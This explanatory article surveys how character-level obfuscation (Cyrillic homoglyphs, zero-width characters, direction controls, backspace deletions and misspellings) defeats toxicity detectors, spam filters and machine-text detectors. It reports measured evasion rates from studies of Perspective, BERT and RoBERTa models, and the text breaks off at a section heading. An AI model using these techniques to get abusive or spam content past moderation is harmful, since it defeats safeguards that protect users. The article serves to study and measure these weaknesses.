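# Toxicity and spam detectors under character-level obfuscation: measured failures and why they persist

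## What is character-level obfuscation?

Character-level obfuscation means changing the characters in a text so that a person still reads the same words but software receives different data. People use it to get messages past spam filters and toxicity detectors (programs that score text for abusive language), or to influence what a search engine returns. Some changes are visible, such as a digit in place of a letter, while others are invisible because computers store text in a different form from the one they display.

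### Code points and glyphs

A computer stores text as a row of numbers. Unicode, the common standard for digital text, assigns each character a number called a code point, such as U+0061 for the Latin letter a. A reader sees a glyph, the shape that a font supplies for that code point. Two code points can have the same glyph, and some have none.

The Unicode standard covers living scripts and many dead ones. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains it, announced a total of over 172,000 characters for version 18.0. Of the 13,047 new characters, 11,328 belong to Small Seal, an old form of Chinese writing, and hardly affect an English-language filter. The problem for such a filter comes from alphabets that share letter shapes, especially Latin, Greek and Cyrillic.

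Unicode's designers deliberately gave lookalikes such as the Greek omicron and the Latin o separate code points. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*, older encodings often had separate characters already, so merging them would have lost information in conversion. Lookalikes also tend to behave differently. For example, the Latin H becomes h in lower case, while the Cyrillic letter of the same shape becomes н.

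Replacing the first a in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter а produces "pаypal", which looks the same in most fonts but has a different number stored for that letter.

| Glyph | p | a | y | p | a | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+0079 | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+006C |
| With Cyrillic а | U+0070 | U+0430 | U+0079 | U+0070 | U+0061 | U+006C |

An equality test, the basic check for whether two strings match, compares these numbers in order. Here it fails at the second position, so a filter with "paypal" on its word list misses the altered version. More elaborate software also fails. *Bad Characters* (2021), a security study of language software by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, reports that Google Translate rendered the ordinary word into Russian as "PayPal" and the altered one as "папа", which means "father".

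Text that looks identical can also be stored differently with no attacker involved. For example, the letter ä can be one code point, or an a followed by a separate umlaut. Normalisation removes that difference by converting different encodings of a text to one standard form, but converting to Unicode's standard forms does not turn the Cyrillic а into a Latin a.

### Four families of imperceptible change

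Boucher and colleagues sorted the changes that a reader cannot see into four families: homoglyphs, invisible characters, reorderings and deletions.

Homoglyphs are characters that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different code points. For example, the Cyrillic а in "pаypal" looks like a Latin a. The Unicode Consortium publishes a file of such lookalikes, which contains about 6,565 characters according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by the developer paultendo. Whether a given pair passes unnoticed depends on the font, since a type designer can draw the two characters differently.

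An invisible character is a valid code point that normally displays nothing, such as the zero-width space. Boucher and colleagues printed the string "123" in their introduction with 97 invisible characters after it, so a program counts 100 characters where a reader sees three. A rare character missing from a font doesn't count as invisible, because most systems display a placeholder box for it. A service can't simply delete all invisible characters, because some languages need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a similar character to display correctly.

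Reorderings rely on direction controls, code points that change the order in which characters are displayed but not the order in which they are stored. Unicode needs them because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and can share a line with left-to-right text, as when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. In one example from *Bad Characters*, the reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321 and a direction control reverses them on screen. The French translation that came back named account 4321.

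Deletions use control characters, such as the backspace, that erase neighbouring characters on display. If someone inserts a stray letter followed by a backspace, the software receives both characters but the screen shows neither. Deletions are the hardest of the four families to use in practice. The researchers' companion website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, warns that they display as intended only in some settings. Most systems also leave out erased text when a user copies and pastes, so an attacker generally has to send the raw characters directly to the model.

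### Visible changes

Misspellings and digits used as letters ("m0ney") are also character-level obfuscation, and researchers studied them first. *Bad Characters* distinguishes changes a reader can notice from imperceptible ones. A change is imperceptible if a rendering engine that follows the standard draws the text exactly as before, or if an average reader with common fonts would miss the difference because it is so slight.

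Earlier attack programs mostly make edits that a human moderator can spot at a glance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) describes DeepWordBug as swapping two neighbouring letters, or replacing, deleting or inserting one. TextBugger can also put a space inside a word, replace a letter with one of similar shape, or replace a whole word with one of similar meaning. When a homoglyph is used instead, the moderator sees an ordinary sentence and cannot tell from the screen why the filter let it through.

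The line between visible and imperceptible obfuscation is blurry because it depends on the font. In many fonts "rn" passes for "m", and the digit in "Paypa1" can be visible on one screen but imperceptible on another. The Unicode Consortium reported that the digit 1 and the lowercase l were essentially identical in roughly 30% of the fonts on the computer used to write its security report.

People mix alphabets for legitimate reasons, so a filter that blocked every mixture would block harmless text. Russian writers put Latin abbreviations next to Cyrillic words, and the Unicode Consortium lists names such as Toys-Я-Us that mix alphabets for style.

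### Three kinds of system

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a score, often on a scale from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. A website's operator picks a threshold, and the site hides comments that score above it or passes them to a moderator. Instead of running a classifier themselves, many sites send text to a moderation API, a hosted service that returns scores or labels. In *Bad Characters*, a one-line insult scored 96.8% toxic as written and 8.2% after the researchers added deletions that left its appearance unchanged. A site with a threshold of 80%, for example, would have acted on the first version and published the second.

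Spam filters usually combine the wording of a message with signals about its sender and links, so they can still catch a message with disguised wording if it comes from a suspect address. A test that gives a classifier only the message text measures just one part of such a filter.

A search engine builds an index, a table of which words occur on which pages, and matches each query to it. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues argue in *Boosting Big Brother* that altered words on a page can keep it out of the results for the ordinary spelling, and that an altered query can miss pages whose text is normal. The user then gets different results or none, rather than the wrong label a toxicity detector would produce.

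### How researchers measure the damage

Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. Its detector flags 90 of the toxic comments and 18 of the 900 harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of truly toxic texts that the detector catches: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- A false positive is a harmless text that the detector flags. There are 18, which is 2% of the harmless comments.

Now a tester makes one perturbation, a change meant to alter the system's output, in each toxic comment and runs the detector again. The detector catches 36 of them, all among the 90 it caught the first time, so recall has dropped to 36%. The evasion rate is the share of those 90 comments that the detector now misses, which is 54 out of 90, or 60%.

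Both figures describe the same test, but they can rank two detectors differently. A poor detector might catch 20 of the 100 toxic comments before the change and 16 after it. Its evasion rate is only 20%, compared with 60% for the other detector, yet it now catches fewer than half as many toxic comments. Recall can also mislead. An operator who lowers the threshold will catch more toxic comments but also flag more harmless ones, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false positives.

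The perturbation budget is the number of changes that a tester allows in one text. In the example it was one. Boucher and colleagues ran their experiments with budgets from zero to five. One unit of budget allows one invisible character, one homoglyph, one deletion or one reordering, but a deletion takes two characters and a reordering takes ten. A budget of five can therefore add five code points to a text or fifty, depending on the family. The budget also doesn't scale with the length of the text, so five changes are a lot in a six-word comment and very few in a long e-mail.

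A budget also doesn't limit the number of attempts. The researchers used a search program that started with 32 candidate versions of a text and improved them over up to ten rounds, guided by the model's output. Someone who posts a comment once and guesses where to put a homoglyph has the same budget but much less help finding an effective change.

### Early history

Lookalike characters first became famous for deceiving people. In July 2000 someone registered PayPaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, copied PayPal's web page and e-mailed PayPal users that $827 was waiting for them. Avi Rubin, who reported the scheme that month in RISKS Digest (2000), wrote that the copy sent each victim's password to a free e-mail account. The following January, Sollitto (2001), writing from PayPal, called the site "infamous" in *Apparent spam scam using Paypal*. The trick didn't require Unicode,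 because both letters are in ASCII, the much smaller character set that preceded it.

Domain names in other alphabets then widened the choice of lookalikes. Mark Davis drafted a Unicode security report in October 2004 (Davis, 2004). The following January, a security researcher, Johanson (2005), warned browser makers that their browsers displayed such names without protection, and he went public on 6 February. A bug report to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the Cyrillic а from the example above in an address that looked like PayPal's but opened a different site. The Unicode Consortium finished its report by July, and Cover Pages (2005), a news service on document standards, gave visual spoofing as the reason for it.

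These reports deal mainly with identifiers such as domain names, where the danger is that a person mistakes one string for another. The Unicode Consortium observes that a machine has no difficulty telling two different character sequences apart. With a filter, the danger is instead that the software treats a familiar word as an unknown one, even though a person reads the message correctly.

Senders of spam and phishing emails were using character-level obfuscation by 2018. That year, developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, discussed zero-width characters that had turned up in sextortion scams. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of zero-width attacks on commercial text services, reports that late in 2018 the security company Avanan found phishing emails that used these characters to hide malicious links from Microsoft's Office 365. Boucher and colleagues write that spam-filter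 designers knew of such tricks but did not count them among their main concerns.

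## Why does one changed character alter a detector's verdict?

A detector converts text into numbers before classifying it, and a changed character usually causes the error during that conversion. *Fall of Giants* calls this step indexing. During training, the developer fixes a vocabulary, which is a list of the words, word pieces or characters that the system recognises. The system then looks up each unit of a new text in that list. If a unit is missing, the software either drops it or replaces it with a standard "unknown" marker.

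How much evidence disappears depends largely on the size of the units. Replacing the i in "funding" with the Cyrillic і gives "fundіng", and the table shows how five designs handle both versions. The splits are illustrative, because each tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a language model processes) has its own vocabulary.

| Design | Input for "funding" | Input for "fundіng" | Evidence lost |
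|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | a string that matches an entry | a string that matches nothing | the whole word |
| Word-count filter | one count of "funding" | an unrecognised word | the weight of that word |
| Subword model, fixed vocabulary | funding | fund + і + ng, or an "unknown" marker | some or all of what the model learned about the word |
| Byte-level subword model | funding | fund + the two bytes of і + ng | some of what the model learned about the word |
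| Character-level model | f, u, n, d, i, n, g | f, u, n, d, і, n, g | one letter in seven |

### Keyword lists and word counts

A keyword list misses "fundіng" just as it missed the altered "paypal", because a word with six correct letters out of seven is not a match. *Fall of Giants* measured the effect on VaderSentiment, a free program similar to a keyword list that scores text using a dictionary of rated words. The researchers put one zero-width character into each negative word of 1,094 hateful tweets, and the median negativity score fell from 0.35 to 0. The drop is less surprising given that they had used VaderSentiment itself to choose the words, so the change hid exactly the words on which its score depended.

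A word-count filter combines the evidence from the words in a message, often using a method called naive Bayes. From past mail, the filter estimates each word's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that a message is spam before its words are considered, and multiplies them by the ratio of every word it recognises. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words such as "funding" and "approved" tend to appear together.

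In this example with invented numbers, spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A message contains three words that the filter knows: "funding", with a ratio of 20; "approved", with a ratio of 5; and "meeting", which is more common in legitimate mail, with a ratio of 0.2.

| Message | Calculation | Spam odds | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 × 20 × 5 × 0.2 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
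| "funding" unrecognised | 1 × 5 × 0.2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| "approved" unrecognised | 1 × 20 × 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| "meeting" unrecognised | 1 × 20 × 5 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Replacing one letter of "funding" with a Cyrillic one moves the filter from near certainty that the message is spam to even odds. Doing the same to "meeting" would backfire, because it would remove the only evidence that the message isn't spam. The swap may not change the verdict if other words also strongly suggest spam. If they multiplied the odds by a further 50, losing "funding" would only reduce the odds from 1,000:1 to 50:1, and the filter would still put the probability of spam at 98%.

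The 50% figure assumes that the filter drops words it doesn't recognise. If it instead counts them all under one "unknown" marker, that marker has its own likelihood ratio. If the marker is three times as common in spam, the odds of spam are 3 to 1, a 75% probability. A filter trained on spam containing "fundіng" can hold a separate ratio for that spelling, perhaps above 20, since few honest senders would write it.

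### Subword models

Language models split text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For each token, the model has an embedding, a row of numbers learned from the texts in which the token appeared. If "funding" is a single token, its embedding reflects thousands of sentences about money. Changing a character in the word produces different tokens, so the model doesn't use that embedding.

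BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces. If the vocabulary includes the Cyrillic і, the tokenizer can split "funding" written with that letter into "fund", "і" and "ng". The model still gets one useful piece, followed by two that rarely appear in that position in its training data. If the vocabulary lacks the letter, the tokenizer replaces the whole word with an "unknown" marker, and the model receives only the fact that a word was there. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on fact-checking software, describes both outcomes for a BERT classifier. Its search program often selected names and main verbs, which were essential to the claim being checked.

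Byte-level subword models avoid the "unknown" marker because they can represent any character as one or more bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode text, each letter of "funding" takes one byte and the Cyrillic і takes two. The altered word is eight bytes long, and six of them match the original. According to *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2024), the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 consists of the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text. A merge joins two neighbouring units that often occurred together in the tokenizer's training text, so a common word can end up as one token. The two Cyrillic bytes interrupt the sequence of merges that would have produced "funding".

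A byte-level tokenizer can represent any string, because every string can be written in bytes. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports that most current open models use this design or a similar one that falls back to bytes for characters outside its vocabulary. But the model can still perform badly on unfamiliar tokens. Boucher and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a Facebook model with a byte-level vocabulary, on judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A single imperceptible change lowered its accuracy considerably.

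The best evidence that the tokenizer itself causes part of the loss comes from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 14 language models trained with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data but different tokenizers. The models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy on English text with noise, which included homoglyphs, typos, scanning errors and bad spacing. In one Turkish example, a small spacing mistake in "gün sayısı" ("day count") made Llama-3.2's tokenizer split the whole phrase into gü, ns, ay and ısı. The models answered multiple-choice questions, so their losses don't measure how much accuracy a toxicity detector would lose.

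### Character-level models

A character-level model receives six of the seven letters of "fundіng" unchanged and in the right places. The seventh, a Cyrillic letter, may be in the model's vocabulary. If it isn't, the model may replace it with an "unknown" marker or drop it, leaving "fundng".

This choice can decide whether adding invisible characters has any effect. In another experiment for *Fall of Giants*, the researchers trained classifiers to label tweets as positive or negative, then put zero-width characters into the negative words of about 75,000 negative tweets. The table gives the share that four neural networks wrongly labelled positive.

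| Units | Unrecognised units | Unaltered tweets | One character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Words | marked "unknown" | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Characters | marked "unknown" | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Characters | dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

For the word-based networks, one invisible character already makes a word unrecognisable, so adding more achieves nothing. For the character-based network with an "unknown" marker, every extra character adds another marker, and the errors keep rising. The network that drops unrecognised characters simply gets the original tweet back. (Its error rate should then have stayed at 5.3%, so something besides the invisible characters must have differed slightly between the two sets.)

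*Fall of Giants* concludes that models with an "unknown" marker are generally more vulnerable. Its figures support this for characters but not for words, where the two networks did almost equally badly. Dropping unknown characters doesn't always help either. A simpler classifier in the same experiment counted sequences of up to five characters and ignored any sequence it didn't recognise. Its errors still rose from 12% to 30%, probably because an invisible character inside a familiar sequence makes the whole sequence unfamiliar.

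### What each family of change does to the input

*Bad Characters* describes the effect of the four families on a model with an "unknown" marker:

- An invisible character between two words adds a marker between them and leaves the words intact. Inside a word, it can also split the word into several shorter ones.
- A homoglyph turns the token that contains it into a marker if the vocabulary lacks that token. If the vocabulary has it, the model uses the embedding of a rarer token, which is likely to be of lower quality.
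- A reordering adds direction controls, which act like invisible characters, and gives the model the letters in stored order, for example "gnidnuf".
- A deletion adds a control character, which also acts like an invisible character, and leaves the stray letter in the model's input.

In a byte-level model, the markers would be rare tokens instead, but the rest of the explanation still applies. Boucher and colleagues also expect "unknown" markers to change how attention-based models treat nearby ordinary words, because attention lets surrounding tokens influence how each token is interpreted.

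One result didn't fit this account. Invisible characters had no effect on an open-source toxicity classifier published by IBM, although the other three families did. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned to handle invisible characters from its training data, or that its tokenizer may ignore the ones they used. They consider the second explanation more likely, probably rightly. If the tokenizer discards the characters, the model receives exactly the same input as before, whereas a model that had learned to handle them would probably still make an occasional extra mistake. Invisible characters also had no effect on two of their other models, one built on BERT and one on DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, and training data is unlikely to have protected all three. Comparing the tokenizer's output for an altered and an unaltered sentence would show which explanation is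 correct.

### How the effect grows with the number of changes

One changed letter can alter the verdict on a short message, but a long text usually contains much other evidence. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured how the effect grows with the number of changes. They tested a RoBERTa detector that labels English text as human- or machine-written, replacing an increasing share of the characters in machine-written texts with homoglyphs.

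| Share of characters replaced | Average replacements per text | Evasion rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

The evasion rate rises fastest between 5% and 10% replacement and barely changes after 15%. Going from 20% to 30% added 29 replacements per text, but no more texts evaded detection.

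At each rate, the mean score is almost the same as the share of texts that the detector still catches: 0.682 and 68% at the 10% rate, 0.590 and 59% at the 20% rate. You'd expect this if nearly every text scored close to 1 or close to 0. The mean therefore probably falls because some texts' scores collapse while the rest barely change however many letters are replaced, rather than because every score drops a little. Creanga and Dinu don't explain why about three-fifths of the texts keep their high scores.

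Unless Creanga and Dinu replaced the standard tokenizer, their detector received rare tokens but no "unknown" markers. They attribute the evasions to homoglyphs turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones, and they mention the marker specifically. However, *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced the model, describes a vocabulary of about 50,000 byte-level units that can encode any text without unknown tokens. Rare tokens preserve the identity of the text they encode, which a marker would erase, so further training on altered text could in principle teach the model to read them.

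The plateau at 41% isn't a general property of RoBERTa detectors either. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) tested another on GPT-2 text. Replacing only 1.5% of the characters, all of them a's and e's, cut its recall from 97.44% to 13.57%. Replacing every a and e cut it to 0.26%. The choice of letter also mattered. At the same 1.5% rate, recall was 16% when they changed only e's and 37% when they changed only c's. *SilverSpeak* (2024) tested seven detectors of machine-written text and found that enough homoglyphs left the verdicts of all seven almost uncorrelated with the truth, but the share of characters that had to be replaced also varied by detector.

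Part of the variation probably comes from how much of the text each detector's score depends on. Creanga and Dinu also tried swapping single words for plausible alternatives, and in 49 of 50 texts they found no swap that lowered the score enough to be worth making. A detector that draws on the whole text tends to take many changes to fool. In a short insult, one or two words may account for most of the score, so a single change can be enough.

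A detector may flag unfamiliar text as suspicious or let it through, depending on what it has learned to look for. Wolff and Wolff argue that their detector of machine-written text had in effect learned what is typical of such text and labelled everything else human. They checked how far down GPT-2's list of likely next words each actual word came. The average position was 14 in machine-written text, 128 in human text and 371 in machine-written text with homoglyphs. By this measure, the altered text was even less like human writing than the original, yet the detector labelled it human. A toxicity detector that has learned to look for signs of abuse would similarly miss altered abuse, since a word it can't recognise gives it no reason to flag the comment.

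### Thresholds

A site that acts on a score checks only whether it is above or below a threshold. In the naive Bayes example, altering "approved" only lowers the spam probability from 95% to 80%. If the threshold is 90%, the filter blocks the original message and delivers the altered one, just as it would if the probability had dropped to 5%.

Whether a drop in score changes the verdict depends on where the score started. Suppose a site hides comments that score above 0.90, and one invisible character lowers every comment's score by 0.05. A comment that scored 0.99 drops to 0.94 and stays hidden, while one that scored 0.93 drops to 0.88 and appears on the site. The loss of recall therefore depends on how many toxic comments originally scored just above the threshold. A service can also look robust by its average score and still miss comments. In *Fall of Giants*, for example, the median score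 from Google's toxicity service Perspective fell only from 0.95 to 0.84, but that is enough to cross a threshold of 0.90.

Lowering the threshold to make up for the fall brings more false positives, and Creanga and Dinu's detector already produced many at the default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, it caught 98.5% of unaltered machine-written texts but also flagged 76.3% of the human-written research abstracts, a higher share than the 59% of machine-written texts it caught after 20% of their characters had changed. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives but reduced recall on unaltered text to 1.2%.

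In the same comparison, homoglyph attacks succeeded 30% of the time at the default threshold and 97% at the strict one. Creanga and Dinu don't say which substitution rate they used for the 30% figure, which is lower than the 41% in their main experiment. The 97% figure is almost no evidence of how well homoglyphs work, because at that threshold the detector already missed nearly 99% of unaltered machine-written texts.

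## How much did commercial toxicity detectors lose in controlled tests?

In tests between 2017 and 2021, the losses of commercial toxicity detectors ranged from slight to nearly total. Much of the difference came from how the testers chose their edits. A program that queried a service repeatedly and kept the edits that worked got most toxic comments past it. A fixed rule that put one invisible character into each negative word lowered the typical score only a little.

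Researchers most often tested Perspective, a moderation API from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw. Its developers collected millions of comments, asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and trained a model on the ratings. In early 2017 The New York Times was planning to run all its reader comments through Perspective so that moderators could review the flagged ones first.

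Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tried misspellings on Perspective's demonstration site in February 2017 (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). In 2018, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues repeated the test and also attacked seven open hate-speech models (*All You Need is "Love"*). Li, Ji and colleagues automated the search for effective edits that same year and ran it against five systems (*TextBugger*). In 2021, *Fall of Giants* and a paper by Boucher and colleagues tested changes that a reader can't see.

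| Change | System | Tested by | Sample | Edits allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Perspective (commercial) | Hosseini and colleagues | 9 demonstration phrases | no limit, chosen by hand | scores of 0.79–0.91 fell to 0.02–0.20 |
| Visible | Perspective (commercial) | Gröndahl and colleagues | the same 9 phrases | the 2017 edits | scores of 0.88–0.99 fell to 0.38–0.94 |
| Visible | Perspective, ParallelDots, Aylien (commercial) | Li and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | no fixed number, chosen by a search program | evasion rates of 60%, 82% and 68% |
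| Visible | IBM Natural Language Classifier, fastText (trained by the researchers) | Li and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | no fixed number, chosen by a search program | evasion rates of 62% and 58% |
| Visible | 7 open models | Gröndahl and colleagues | hateful texts from each model's test set | a fixed rule for the whole text | from no loss to total failure |
| Imperceptible | Perspective, Microsoft Content Moderator (commercial) | *Fall of Giants* | 1,094 hateful tweets | one invisible character per negative word, or one between every two letters | median scores fell by 0.02 to 0.13 |
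| Imperceptible | Perspective (commercial) | Boucher and colleagues | 50 toxic sentences | 0 to 5 | shown only as a graph |
| Imperceptible | IBM Toxic Content Classifier (open) | Boucher and colleagues | 250 toxic sentences | 0 to 5 | up to 75% loss under three families, none under invisible characters |

### The same nine phrases in 2017 and 2018

Hosseini and colleagues took their nine phrases from the examples on Perspective's site, which dealt with climate change, Brexit and the US election. In each phrase they altered the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, inserting a dot or putting spaces between all the letters. The toxicity score for "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 0.89 to 0.17 when they swapped two letters of "stupid".

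They also added "not" to each phrase. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 0.83, and the average over the nine phrases fell only from 0.85 to 0.76, whereas misspellings brought it down to 0.14. So the score depended heavily on whether Perspective recognised the insult, and rather little on the meaning of the sentence. A detector like that wrongly flags harmless uses of a word and misses the same word when someone misspells it.

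The researchers tried different edits on each phrase until its score dropped. They found an effective edit for all nine phrases but didn't count the failed attempts, so their result doesn't show how often a given edit works. They noted that Perspective was "somewhat robust" when they altered the toxic words at random.

Gröndahl and colleagues entered the same phrases with the same edits in 2018, got much higher toxicity scores, and concluded that Google had updated Perspective. They then tried a cruder change, removing all the spaces from a phrase and adding the word "love".

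| Version of the nine phrases | Year | Range of scores | Mean | Below 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2017 | 0.79–0.91 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| With the 2017 edits | 2017 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.14 | 9 | 9 |
| As written | 2018 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| With the 2017 edits | 2018 | 0.38–0.94 | 0.72 | 6 | 1 |
| Without spaces, plus "love" | 2018 | 0.15–0.37 | 0.34 | 9 | 9 |

How much the update helped depends on the threshold a site used. In 2018, a site that acted on scores above 0.5 would have caught eight of the nine misspelled phrases, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would have caught only three. Results on these phrases may also overstate the improvement, because the phrases had been public for a year and Google's developers could have trained the new version on them.

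In the last row, eight of the nine phrases scored either 0.35 or 0.37, regardless of content. Hosseini and colleagues had found in 2017 that Perspective gave 0.34 to most misspelled and random words. The similarity suggests that Perspective no longer recognised anything in these phrases once the spaces were removed, and returned roughly its default score for unfamiliar text. All eight scores fell below 0.40, which Gröndahl and colleagues note was then Perspective's own upper limit for the label "unlikely to be considered toxic".

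### Fixed rules against open models

Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven open models from four earlier papers. None was sold as a service, but they are useful for comparison because the researchers knew how each was built and could run thousands of texts through them. Two of the models processed text as characters and five as words.

The attacks used fixed rules and no feedback from the model. One rule swapped two inner letters in words of at least four letters, another replaced letters with digits, and two more added or removed spaces. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and run from 0 to 1.

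| Models | Unaltered | Swapped letters | Digits for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 character-level | 0.75 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54–0.56 |
| 5 word-level | 0.43–0.76 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.00–0.01 |

The researchers altered only the hateful texts, so the false positives stayed the same and any fall in F1 came from lost recall. The percentage fall in F1 is usually smaller than the percentage fall in recall. In the first section's example, the detector's recall fell by 60%, from 90% to 36%, while its F1 fell by 46%, from 0.87 to 0.47.

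A score of 0.00 means that the model caught none or almost none of the hateful texts. Removing the spaces reduced all but one of the word-level models to this score, and the last scored 0.01, because a word-level model treats a sentence without spaces as one long unknown word. Gröndahl and colleagues found that one of these models associated its "unknown" marker with harmless text. That model had seemed unusually good at letting through offensive tweets that weren't hateful, but only because it didn't recognise over 40% of the words in them.

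In the same study, researchers also tested six of the models on unaltered text from datasets they were not trained on. F1 scores, here averaged over hateful and ordinary texts, fell from between 0.70 and 0.86 on the dataset each model was trained on to between 0.11 and 0.51. Moving a model to another site's comments could therefore reduce its performance as much as a deliberate attack. It also means that a loss measured on tweets may not hold for other text, such as comments under a newspaper article.

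### Letting a program search for the edits

Li and colleagues used a program, TextBugger, instead of manual trial and error. It finds the words that contribute most to a text's score, tries several small edits on each, and keeps the edit that lowers the score most. It has no fixed limit on the number of edits and continues until the service changes its label or the text's meaning has drifted too far from the original, as measured by a separate model. Against the toxicity detectors, it mostly replaced letters with lookalikes or with neighbours on the keyboard, and it replaced whole words least often.

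The dataset contained 12,630 toxic and 12,630 harmless Wikipedia comments, with an average length of 55 words. Li and colleagues ran an older program, DeepWordBug, on the same systems for comparison.

| System | Accuracy on unaltered comments | Evasion rate, DeepWordBug | Evasion rate, TextBugger | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
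| fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

TextBugger's successful attacks on Perspective changed about three words in a comment of average length. Perspective had scored 98.7% accuracy on a balanced set, so it must have caught at least 97% of the toxic comments. If TextBugger then got 60.1% of those past it, recall fell to about 39%. The starting accuracy probably overstates how well Perspective did on new comments, because the test comments came from a public competition that Jigsaw had set up, and Perspective may have seen many of them in training.

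The IBM and fastText rows are weak evidence of how any product performs, because both companies supplied only the software. The researchers trained the two classifiers themselves on part of the same Wikipedia data.

An evasion rate depends on the attack program as well as the detector, as the two middle columns show. Against DeepWordBug, the IBM classifier has an evasion rate of 9%, by far the lowest of the five. Against TextBugger, it does slightly worse than Perspective, so a detector's good result in one test may only mean that the attack program was weak.

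Readers classified the edited texts almost as accurately as the unaltered ones. Li and colleagues mixed 500 edited texts, some of which were film reviews, with 500 unaltered ones and asked 297 people to judge them. The participants gave the original label to 94.9% of the edited texts and the correct label to 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They also marked anything that looked suspicious, and found 30% of the program's edits and 38% of the original writers' mistakes, so the edits were, if anything, less conspicuous than ordinary typos.

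### Changes that readers can't see

In *Fall of Giants*, Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti tested twelve commercial text services with invisible characters. Eleven were affected, eight of them strongly, but the two toxicity detectors held up comparatively well.

| Service | Unaltered tweets | One character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
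| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

These are median scores, and *Fall of Giants* gives no recall or evasion rate, but half the tweets score at or below the median, which allows a rough conclusion. With a threshold of 0.90, at least half of the altered tweets would have got past Perspective under either rule. Microsoft's service would still have caught at least half of the tweets with one character inserted per word, but would have missed at least half of those with a character between every two letters.

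Pajola and Conti call both services "highly resistant" and also vulnerable, which is fair if they mean that the drop was small but real. Their test was mild. They treated every tweet the same way, without searching for the best position for each change. They also used the sentiment program VaderSentiment to choose which words to alter, and the words it rates as negative are not always the ones that make a comment toxic. They left the "autocorrect" option on in Microsoft's tool, which may have repaired some words before the detector scored them. They didn't report a run with the option off, so its effect is unknown.

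Boucher and colleagues used a search program to find imperceptible changes that would fool IBM's open-source Toxic Content Classifier. They tested it on 250 Wikipedia comment sentences that raters had labelled toxic, with a budget of zero to five changes per sentence. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions each reduced the share of sentences the classifier caught, by up to 75%. The paper doesn't say whether that means 75 percentage points or three-quarters of the original recall. If the classifier caught 90% of the sentences at first, it would have ended up catching 15% on the first reading and about 22% on the second, so it would have missed most of them either way. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokenizer discards them.

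The insult whose toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2% was a seven-word sentence with five deletions, the most allowed under the largest edit budget. The researchers chose it to illustrate the attack, so it shows how large a drop can be but can't be used to estimate the average.

For Perspective, they repeated the experiment with 50 sentences and published the results only as a graph. According to their summary, every system they tested was vulnerable to at least three of the four families, but invisible characters had no effect on "toxic content" models. If that includes Perspective, it conflicts with the drop that *Fall of Giants* measured. The two results could both be right, because the studies altered different texts, and one measured the median score while the other measured the share of sentences caught. A sentence whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.84 would still be caught at a threshold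 of 0.5.

### What a search program shows about ordinary users

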